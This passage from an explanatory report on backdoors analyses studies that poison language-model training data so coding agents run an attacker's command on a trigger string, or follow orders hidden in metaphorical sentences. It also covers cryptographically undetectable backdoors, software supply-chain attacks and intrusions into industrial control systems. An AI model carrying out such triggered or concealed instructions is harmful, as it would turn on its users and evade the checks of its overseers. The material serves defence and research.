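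The headline figures of 92.7 and 10.5 per cent are both Pass@32, which counts an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works. The team defends this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker trying to break into a company with many machines, but a person who makes a single request faces the single-attempt risk, which is about one in two for the ordinary string and one in 55 for the rare one. The single-attempt rates are also fairer to compare with the attack success rates in other studies.

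If every request had the same 1.8 per cent chance of setting off the rare-string backdoor at each attempt, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 44 per cent of requests. The actual figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests.

The backdoor survived clean training and became more effective. With the ordinary string, the largest model's Pass@32 rate rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, and the later stages barely changed it. The pretrained model had learned the association but had not yet been trained to act as an agent. Fine-tuning trained it in the format it needed to use that association.

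The team's ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Poisoned and clean versions of the largest model scored 58.5 and 58.3 per cent on general benchmarks. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. After the clean training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when the team replaced the rare string with a harmless identifier. This last test is close to a measure of near-trigger accuracy, although the team did not choose the identifier to resemble the trigger.

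The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the requests used to test them. The team tested the ordinary string in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a fairly natural step. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as checking files and logs, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. An attacker might face the same difference in practice, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task. The reported checks also didn't include set-up requests with another company's name in the path, which would have shown how precisely the model had learned the ordinary trigger.

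The researchers counted commands in the model's output and did not attack a live machine. Another language model judged that 98.5 per cent of a sample of the ordinary-string commands would have worked as written. A real agent might run in a restricted environment or need a person's permission before running a command.

**Growth with model size.** Models of all three sizes read the same amount of text and the same poison, so greater exposure does not explain why the larger ones did worse. Individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. For the imitation conversations, success rose with size only with the ordinary string, where Pass@32 went from zero in the smallest model to 3.2 per cent in the largest. With the rare string, the rates stayed close to zero at every size. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that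 success rises with size in every configuration, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. This expectation extrapolates from three small model sizes to models that are orders of magnitude larger and train on far more clean text.

**Amount of poison needed.** The 0.1 per cent share amounted to about 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents. The team also tested much smaller amounts, using the rare string and one run at each level. With 50,000 documents, the largest model's Pass@32 rate fell from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent. With 2,500 documents it was 1.4 per cent, a slight rise that the team attributes to chance.

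The lowest share, 0.0005 per cent, is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish. A similar quantity of text can therefore leave some trace of a much more dangerous behaviour, even after clean training, but the comparison doesn't establish that this quantity is enough for a useful attack. Souly and colleagues measured a strong effect straight after pretraining, whereas the 1.4 per cent in the newer study corresponds to 0.07 per cent of single attempts, or about 22 of 32,000 outputs, in one model.

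The comparison also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of documents, and 2,500 is ten times their 250. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, in five runs across the three model sizes, the attack failed every time. But Hu's documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each against nearly 1,700, so matching either count would not make the experiments equivalent. A command that must survive several stages of training probably needs more poison than gibberish does, but the experiments don't show how much more, or whether the amount stays constant as training sets grow. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 per cent on a smaller training set, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8 per cent on a larger one. These were single runs, but they don't support the idea that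 a fixed number of documents works equally well at every size.

### Control beyond a single response

Each backdoor described so far produces one kind of behaviour, which the attacker must choose before training. The agent's command avoids this limit by fetching a program that the attacker can change. *CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026) avoids it inside the model, by teaching the model a way to read hidden instructions.

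Their poisoned examples, published in May, show the model how to express one meaning through statements about something else. For instance, a sentence about a fungus drawing nutrients from its host can stand for an order to search a database for a total, with the host as the database and the nutrients as the figures. The examples include the reasoning that links the two, so the model learns the method and can apply it to new sentences. An attacker could then put an innocent-looking sentence on a web page and have the model follow the order hidden in it. In a second version, the model uses the same method to hide private information in its answer.

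A filter has no fixed trigger phrase to look for, and rewording the sentence may leave its meaning intact. Shao and colleagues tested five models. When 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the models followed hidden orders with an effectiveness above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed on concealed information with an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.93. When 1 per cent was poisoned, the attack kept about nine-tenths of its effectiveness. The attack still succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time after defences against backdoors and up to 98 per cent after defences against hidden instructions, though these are the highest rates, not averages.

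This attacker needs more control over the training data than someone who posts web pages. The victim must fine-tune a model on a dataset the attacker has prepared or contaminated, and even a poisoned share of 1 per cent is ten times the highest used in the agent study. Public fine-tuning datasets make such an attack possible, as the experiments with altered chemistry solutions showed.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model worse in stages as a user's requests contain more of the attacker's chosen words. The model first leaves out steps in its reasoning, then makes false steps but still gives the right answer, and finally gets the answer wrong as well. A tester who checked only final answers would miss the first two kinds of damage. The attacker needs access both to the model's later training and to the system that passes users'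 requests to it, because a separate program counts the words and signals to the model which stage to use. That is a demanding requirement, and part of the attack is tampering with ordinary software.

### Can an attacker make a backdoor impossible to find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some circumstances no practical test can detect a backdoor, which is a stronger guarantee for the attacker than a ten-letter trigger that is merely hard to guess. The attacker in the paper is a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions.

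The first proof relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a valid signature in any realistic amount of time, even after seeing many genuine ones.

The dishonest company treats most of a loan application as the message and some inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature. It adds a signature checker, containing only the public key, to the bank's model. When an application arrives, the model does the following:

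1. It works out its normal decision.
2. It checks whether the inconspicuous details form a valid signature for the rest of the application.
3. If they don't, it gives the normal decision. If they do, it gives the decision the company wants.

The company can now sell applicants the small changes that will get their loans approved. The bank can submit as many test applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a digital signature to find one on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but impractical to reverse) exist, as does much of modern cryptography. Anyone who discovers a ten-letter trigger can reuse it, but catching one fraudulent application doesn't help the bank construct another.

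The guarantee covers people who can only query the model. Someone who examines its parameters still can't produce a working trigger, but may well see that the model contains a signature checker. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the checker as easy to discover this way. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary further training doesn't change it, which would preserve the backdoor. A bank that tried to retrain such a model might become suspicious when the model stayed the same.

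The stronger proof in the 2022 paper covers a client who has all the parameters and the training data. It assumes a model with a single hidden layer whose weights the developer draws at random and never adjusts, so training affects only how the model combines that layer's outputs. The dishonest company replaces the random weights with ones that contain a secret pattern, but otherwise follows the procedure exactly, using the client's data. Adding the secret to any input reverses the output of every hidden unit, and so reverses the model's decision.

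Telling the false random numbers from real ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. If they are right, the proof rules out every efficient detection method, including those not yet invented. This backdoor is easier to copy than the one with signatures, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the secret.

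Modern networks have many layers, and developers adjust nearly all of them, so the stronger proof doesn't apply to the models most people use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that the lattice-based backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power, because somebody without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the company's own.

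Bogdanov and colleagues construct such a backdoor in networks with many layers. Their construction still requires a random first layer that training does not change, and later layers that do not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the attacker make two very different inputs produce nearly identical outputs, which nobody else can do efficiently.

Choudhary and colleagues backdoor image classifiers that someone else has already trained, which is closer to everyday practice. They add a faint signal to some of the parameters and hide it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the attack succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. They prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the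 original with harmless noise added. The proof doesn't cover users who have the original file and can compare it with the backdoored one.

**Why the proof does not cover data poisoning.** All these attackers build or edit the model themselves. Kaneko argues that someone who only supplies poisoned examples cannot get the same protection, because training on those examples must teach the model the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. If ordinary training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also make the attacker's training fail.

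Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, an input counted as triggered when the number in a secret position was large. The poisoned models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models did almost as well, at 85 to 93 per cent. In the other test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the poisoned models nor the defender's did better than chance on new inputs, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

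The argument assumes the defender has inputs already marked as triggered or not. The owner of a suspect model usually has no triggered inputs, and Kaneko says that obtaining them is a separate problem, so the argument doesn't make poisoned models easy to check. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. Still, it limits which attackers can benefit from cryptography. A client has reason to worry about cryptographic backdoors when a supplier delivers a finished model, and much less reason when the only danger comes from a stranger's web pages.

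### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the 2022 proof by arguing that defenders may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. It compares this approach to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does. It gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and the user doesn't know which. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 3, and uses the program to calculate 7 + 3, then 5 − 3, and then the sum of the two results, 10 + 2. Each step has at most a 15 per cent chance of error, so all three are correct at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common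 answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong when given that sum directly.

The same idea can protect a model that is accurate on average but wrong on inputs the attacker has chosen. The defender replaces the suspicious input with random ones that look typical, queries the model on those and combines the answers. The defender doesn't need the model's parameters, and the proofs hold however the attacker built the backdoor.

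These methods assume a lot about the task. The user could split 7 + 5 into random pieces because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. Such a method is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model from scratch.

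The 2022 paper proposed a less demanding remedy: run the model several times on each input, adding fresh random noise each time, and average the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to activate the backdoor. An attacker who knows about the defence can plan a larger change, or make the model give wrong answers on every input close to a chosen one. The 2024 method avoids that problem by running the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. That method has no obvious counterpart for language models, since nobody knows how to break an engineer's question about a pump into random questions whose answers add up to the right one.

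## Backdoors in software, updates and model files

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. This should make a backdoor in a program easier to find than one in a model's parameters, but only if the backdoor is in the source code. Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source, and most users receive only the machine code. An attacker who interferes while the machine code is being produced can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source.

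### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, took this idea to its extreme in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which presents its argument in three stages.

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and it can carry any other text along in the copy.
2. A compiler can know something that its source no longer states. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose they want it to understand a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. The old compiler doesn't know the symbol, so they put the number 11 in the source and compile it. The new compiler does know the symbol, so they can now replace the 11 with the symbol and compile again. The number has gone from the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.
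3. A backdoor can pass from compiler to compiler in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he made a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled itself, it put both alterations into the result. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the alterations from the source.

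From then on, the compiled login program had a backdoor even though its source code and the compiler's source code were both clean. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would be even harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode.

Thompson actually tried this on colleagues. According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, they caught it because a bug in his code made the compiler's file one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The programmer Russ Cox later ran the backdoored compiler again and described it on his blog, research!rsc (2023).

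### SolarWinds

The attackers in the SolarWinds case altered source code rather than a compiler. SolarWinds is an American company that sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The attackers got into the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into finished updates, and installed a program that waited for an Orion build to begin. The program swapped one source file for an altered copy, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its digital signature, as usual, and customers installed it as a genuine SolarWinds product.

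The company sent out the altered updates between March and June 2020, according to SecurityWeek. The spying went unnoticed for almost nine months, Reuters reported that December in *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers compromised*. In the same campaign, the intruders broke into FireEye, a security company, and stole the tools it used to test its clients' defences, according to Krebs on Security (2020). FireEye found the Orion backdoor while investigating that theft.

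The word "compromised" in the Reuters headline led to lasting confusion between customers who received the backdoor and customers who were hacked through it. SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and told the US financial regulator that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a version containing the backdoor (filing quoted in Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). The company later estimated, in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, that the attackers had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 customers.

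SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number, but the US government's count was similar, at roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Some recipients never installed the update, and others ran it on isolated networks where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The attackers were also selective. If both of the company's figures are roughly right, they broke into about one in 180 of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor. An attacker who wants to spy for months has good reason to leave most of the backdoors unused, because each use risks discovery.

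### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a file-compression tool included in nearly every Linux system. For years one volunteer did most of the work on it. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful changes. Over the following year, several other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control, which he did. By 2023 Tan was publishing releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

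Tan's versions 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March, both contained a backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository (the shared store of its source), disguised as compressed test files. These files did nothing without the instructions that unpacked them and built them into the library. Those instructions were only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download, so a programmer who read the repository would not have seen them.

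The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. On some Linux systems, the SSH server loads the XZ library indirectly. The backdoor checked incoming login attempts for commands signed with the attacker's secret key and ran them. Without this key, outsiders who probed an affected server could not activate the backdoor, as with the signature checker that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for a bank's loan model.

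Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor anyway. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), which he posted on 29 March, describes logins that used too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux. Tan had also noticed the memory errors and had discussed "fixes" for them on public mailing lists. Partly for that reason, Freund thought it less likely that someone else had taken over Tan's computer (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

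The backdoor had been publicly available for about five weeks. Most of the affected Linux distributions were very new or included each update as it appeared, according to Linux Compatible, so the backdoor had not yet reached the versions that update more slowly, which most servers run.

### LiteLLM, twice in a year

AI developers build their programs from public packages, and attackers compromised several widely used ones in 2026. The best documented case is LiteLLM, which lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in one standard format.

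In March attackers obtained a publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated checks. They used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python packages. The project's source code on GitHub stayed clean, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malicious versions collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that stolen keys of this kind let attackers publish further malicious packages, which steal more keys.

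Early accounts understated the scale. LiteLLM wrote that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000 downloads. PyPI, which runs the servers, says the packages were available for 2 hours 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700. PyPI concludes that between 40 and 50 per cent of installations were set to fetch the newest version. The rest had fixed, or "pinned", an earlier version and so avoided the malware.

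As with SolarWinds, the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of victims, because an automated system may fetch the same package many times a day. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports a better indication of how many companies were affected. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined 153 gigabytes of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. This doesn't show that anyone used the stolen keys against all those companies.

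To improve its defences, LiteLLM then replaced its long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly, separated testing from release and began to sign some of its releases (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*). But on 21 October, its own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) summarises the company's final account of the second attack. In May, staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system. They quickly removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used the key to obtain a credential with control over all the company's repositories, then stole two engineers' credentials. The attacker pointed the release system at a copycat repository whose name differed from the real one by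 a hyphen, then used one engineer's credential to start the release and the other's to approve it. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster.

About four and a half hours after the malware sent out its first batch of stolen data, the attacker was testing whether stolen cloud credentials gave access to paid AI models. On 17 November somebody put similar malware into Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI blocked the first version after 31 minutes and a second after about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates that there were about 150 downloads.

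These attacks had wide reach and needed much less patience than XZ. A bug in the March malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the host machine crashed, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* credits the discovery to that crash. Thompson's compiler and the XZ backdoor also came to light through their makers' mistakes. Cases like these are a poor guide to how often backdoors escape detection, because backdoors made without such mistakes may still be undiscovered.

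### Model files that run code

Suppose the water utility's engineers download a trained model that predicts bearing failures. The file may contain more than the model's numbers, because many developers save models with pickle, a standard Python method that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call functions on the computer, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that copies the engineers' passwords or installs a program for remote access, and the model may still predict bearing failures well.

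Malicious code hidden in a model file is ordinary malware. It runs once, when the file is loaded, with all the permissions of the person who opened it, and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. By contrast, a backdoor in the model's parameters (also called weights) takes effect only when its trigger appears, and it can change only the model's output, which may include an agent's commands.

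The two also need different remedies. Copying the parameters into a format that holds only numbers removes the malicious instructions but leaves a backdoor in the parameters, because that backdoor consists of the numbers themselves.

### Comparing code, and comparing weights

Investigators can check code by reading it, comparing the delivered program with the published source, or building the program again. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared the contents of its earlier packages with the corresponding source and confirmed that they matched. But almost nobody checks that the programs they run match the source, as Cox wrote in an essay excerpted by Tanglao (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

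Attackers can also make code hard to examine. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes packages whose malicious part was encrypted. The decryption key was the name of another component that a real project would probably have loaded and a testing environment would not, so the packages looked like harmless utilities in automated tests. This condition works much like a trigger in a model, but researchers at the security company Island found it by studying the code and could then explain exactly what activated the malware.

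Model weights have no equivalent of source code, and nobody can read a few billion numbers and point to the ones that mean "accept this loan". The nearest equivalent is the training data and training code, but retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, and two runs with the same data and code usually produce different weights because of random choices and small rounding differences. Even an exact repeat would reproduce the backdoor if the training data was poisoned. Comparison works only when someone has altered a finished model and the user can obtain the original file.

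### Which defences would have worked

A signature protects a file only against changes made after signing. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, where attackers inserted the malicious code before the company signed the update, or the XZ attack, where the attacker evidently had the signing key (Liguori 2024, in the mailing-list discussion of Freund's post). A signed record of how a release was made is more useful. In March such a record would have been missing from the LiteLLM packages, because the attackers bypassed the usual release process. In October the record contained the copycat repository's name, so a user who compared it with the real name could have noticed the extra hyphen.

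**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If Orion's build had been reproducible, rebuilding it on a machine the intruders didn't control would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The company or an auditor could have done this, but customers couldn't, because Orion's source is private. With XZ, rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but a difference alone would not have looked suspicious, because archives of this type normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks. Tan could also have put the instructions in the repository, but somebody would have been more likely to read them there.

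**Diverse double-compiling**, which Wheeler developed in a dissertation he defended in 2009, is a way to detect the kind of compiler backdoor Thompson described. The tester takes the source of the suspect compiler and compiles it with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source specifies, though its machine code will differ from the suspect compiler's. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and its builds are reproducible, the final file will be identical, bit for bit, to the one the suspect compiler produces from that source. The second compiler can contain backdoors, as long as none affects this test in the same way. The method would have found nothing at SolarWinds or in XZ, because the compilers in both cases were sound.

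**Component inventories.** An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a program and their versions. It would have recorded the backdoored Orion and XZ releases as legitimate components. It is useful once a backdoor is discovered, because it helps an organisation find where it has the bad version. That matters for packages like LiteLLM, which many people installed unknowingly because another package depended on it.

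**Safer formats and signed models.** Formats such as safetensors store only a model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file doesn't run an attacker's code. A signature on a model can reveal that someone replaced the file after its developer published it. Neither measure applies to attacks on programs, such as SolarWinds and XZ, or detects a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed them.

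**Waiting.** PyPI recommends that developers pin their packages and refuse any version less than, for example, three days old. Either precaution would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked within hours. A three-day delay would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, though a delay of several weeks did protect the slower Linux distributions. SolarWinds customers would have had to wait most of a year. Waiting depends on somebody else finding the malware in the meantime. It also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to exempt those.

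**Isolation.** Unlike most of these measures, isolation was tested in the SolarWinds case. The attackers could not reach customers who had installed the backdoored Orion on isolated networks. A less drastic version blocks outgoing connections except to approved addresses. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends this in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), along with credentials that expire within an hour, so that a malicious package can steal little and has nowhere to send it.

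## How intruders reach industrial control systems

Plant operators also rely on isolated networks to keep attackers out. An intruder who wants to interfere with the waterworks' pump must find a connection into the plant, then work out what to do with the equipment there.

### Two stages of an attack

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack into stages. In the first, the attacker studies the target, breaks in and sets up a channel for sending commands. The attacker then explores the network, steals passwords and documents, and looks for a path to the control system. This resembles ordinary espionage, and many intrusions go no further.

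In the second stage, the attacker builds a tool to produce a chosen effect at one plant, tests it on similar or identical equipment, then installs and runs it. When Assante and Lee wrote, this took money, time and engineers, because two plants with the same controllers can still need different attacks. For example, to overflow the hilltop tank, an intruder has to know how deep it is, which set point stops the pump and how the safety system would respond. A wrong guess may only cut the pump's power and alert the staff. Experimenting on the working plant risks discovery, so a careful attacker works from stolen documents and may buy the same equipment to practise on.

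Defenders rarely see this work, which may continue long after the break-in. Assante and Lee suggest that governments might notice unusual purchases of industrial equipment. Their example of a completed attack is Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. Researchers mostly observed it in 2010, but the campaign may have begun as early as 2006.

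The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on the effect the attacker wants. Assante and Lee consider it much easier to simply disrupt a control system than to make the process misbehave in a planned way.

### Routes into the plant

If a plant's controller is directly reachable from the internet, an attacker can skip most of the first stage. Assante and Lee mention campaigns that used BlackEnergy, a family of malicious software, to try to exploit internet-facing devices, though they don't say how many attempts succeeded. Owners can close this route by taking such devices off the public internet.

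More often, the exposed device is one that organisations put at the edge of their networks to control access, such as a firewall, a router or a virtual private network (VPN) server, which lets staff connect remotely. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and American and allied partners, describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, uses these devices to break in. In one case, the group probably exploited a known flaw in a firewall that its owner hadn't updated. The firewall also stored an administrator's account for the wider network, which the intruders obtained.

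Russian state hackers look for similar openings. *NSA, Partners Issue Advisory Warning of Russian Cyber Actors Targeting Routers* (Jamison, 2026) reports a July warning that a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service was targeting vulnerable network equipment in energy and other sectors.

An intruder who gets in through an internet-facing device usually lands in the office network and then has to cross into the operational technology (OT) network that runs the plant. Volt Typhoon spent nine months doing this at one American water utility. It logged in through the VPN with an administrator's stolen password, then moved to a file server, to the server that checks users' passwords, and eventually to a server next to the OT network. There it looked through connections that staff had saved, which, according to CISA, potentially gave it access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical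 substation.

Attackers can get past the barrier between office and plant by going through suppliers. They can use a maintenance company's remote connection or tamper with software that engineers will install themselves. Havex was a program that collected information from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. Its operators sent infected emails and planted malware on the websites of control-system vendors, but their most productive method was to replace installers on those websites with infected copies. This could work even in plants whose control networks had no internet connection, because engineers carried the installer inside. Assante and Lee found no documented evidence that the Havex attackers went on to the second stage.

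Private mobile networks became a known route only with the attack on Poland's energy sector.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

During snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, compared the attacks to arson in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers asked for no ransom, and their identity is disputed.

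Each wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that is usually unmanned and that the local grid operator monitors remotely. Every affected site had a combined firewall and VPN server that let users log in from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how the attackers got in, because the attackers later wiped these devices. Some of the devices had contained serious flaws in the past. Companies also commonly reuse passwords across several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them.

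On the day, the attackers targeted the controllers that relay readings and commands between the substation and the grid operator. At most of the farms, they logged in with factory-set passwords and replaced the controllers' firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, with a damaged copy. This made the controllers crash and restart endlessly. Some models could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned the check on, and a flaw in it would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

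At other farms the attackers deleted the controllers' files. On some of the computers used as operator displays, they also ran a wiper, malicious software that destroys data with no ransom demand. They failed to guess the passwords of display computers that didn't use the usual one, so those computers were not wiped.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels went on generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access that generation might have been interrupted. Even losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

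At the large heat and power plant, the intrusion began long before December. Between March and July 2025, someone explored the plant's office network, mostly during working hours, with a particular interest in machines with "scada" in their names. In July the intruder copied the database of all the organisation's user accounts. Late in the year, an intruder stole more passwords and data. CERT Polska thinks both periods of activity are consistent with a single attacker but could not fully confirm this.

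On 29 December the attacker used the network's own administration system to send the wiper to computers across the organisation. Antivirus software missed it, but a second security program detected it when it began to alter decoy files that the program had placed on the machines. The program stopped the wiper on more than 100 computers where it was already running, and a modified version failed later the same day. The attacker also overwrote parts of the disks on a server by another method, but the plant continued to supply heat.

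Poland's prime minister said in January that attackers had hit two heat and power plants (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska did not explain until 8 August what had happened at the second, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there on 29 December, so staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated anyway. Its head, Marcin Dudek, described three months of "false leads" and "forgotten remote access devices" in Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026).

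The route ran through a private mobile network, which a grid operator sets up with a phone company so that its equipment can communicate without using the public internet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs it as follows:

1. The attacker entered a wind farm through its firewall.
2. Inside, the attacker logged in to a mobile router that linked the farm's substation to the grid operator's private network.
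3. From 18 December, the attacker searched that network for other devices and found a controller at the heat and power plant. It still had its factory-set password.
4. The controller was also connected to the plant's OT network, so the attacker used it as a bridge.

The grid operator had tried to prevent this kind of attack by requiring its traffic with a substation controller to pass over a serial link, a simple cable connection that carries only a limited kind of message. CERT Polska's January report credited such links with making it harder to attack a grid operator through a substation. But the rule didn't cover the router's administration page, which installers had connected to the farm's ordinary network. The private network also allowed any device on it to contact any other. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that this setting was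 common in Poland and, as far as the team knows, is widespread abroad. The team knows of no earlier attack that reached OT this way.

The attacker spent a week exploring the plant's network. Attempts to log in to its firewall failed, including one with a username linked to a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites. A scan of one part of the network started at the address of the SCADA system, which suggests the attacker already knew where the valuable equipment was. On Christmas Day the attacker connected to three PLCs, probably to prepare for the attack.

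The attacker returned at about 5.30 a.m. on 29 December. According to plant staff, the attacker stopped PLCs and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine shut down, as did the system that treated water for the plant's own use. The attacker also reset ten pieces of communications equipment and gave them unreachable addresses, as at the wind farms, to slow the repairs.

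Staff began recovery at about 7.30, while the attacker was still in the network. They reset the PLCs and restored their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the PLCs' logs. No customers lost heat or electricity.

Before leaving, the attacker disabled the controller that had served as the bridge, then wiped the router and firewall at the wind farm. The router's older software had kept a login record that survived the reset, and investigators recovered it in the laboratory.

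The attackers evidently planned their campaign, but much of it depended on unchanged passwords and connections that nobody had reviewed. Their second stage also took fairly little effort. They reset the same type of communications equipment in the same way at the farms and the smaller plant, with at least some automation, and none of the reported damage required a detailed model of a turbine.

### Volt Typhoon and prepositioning

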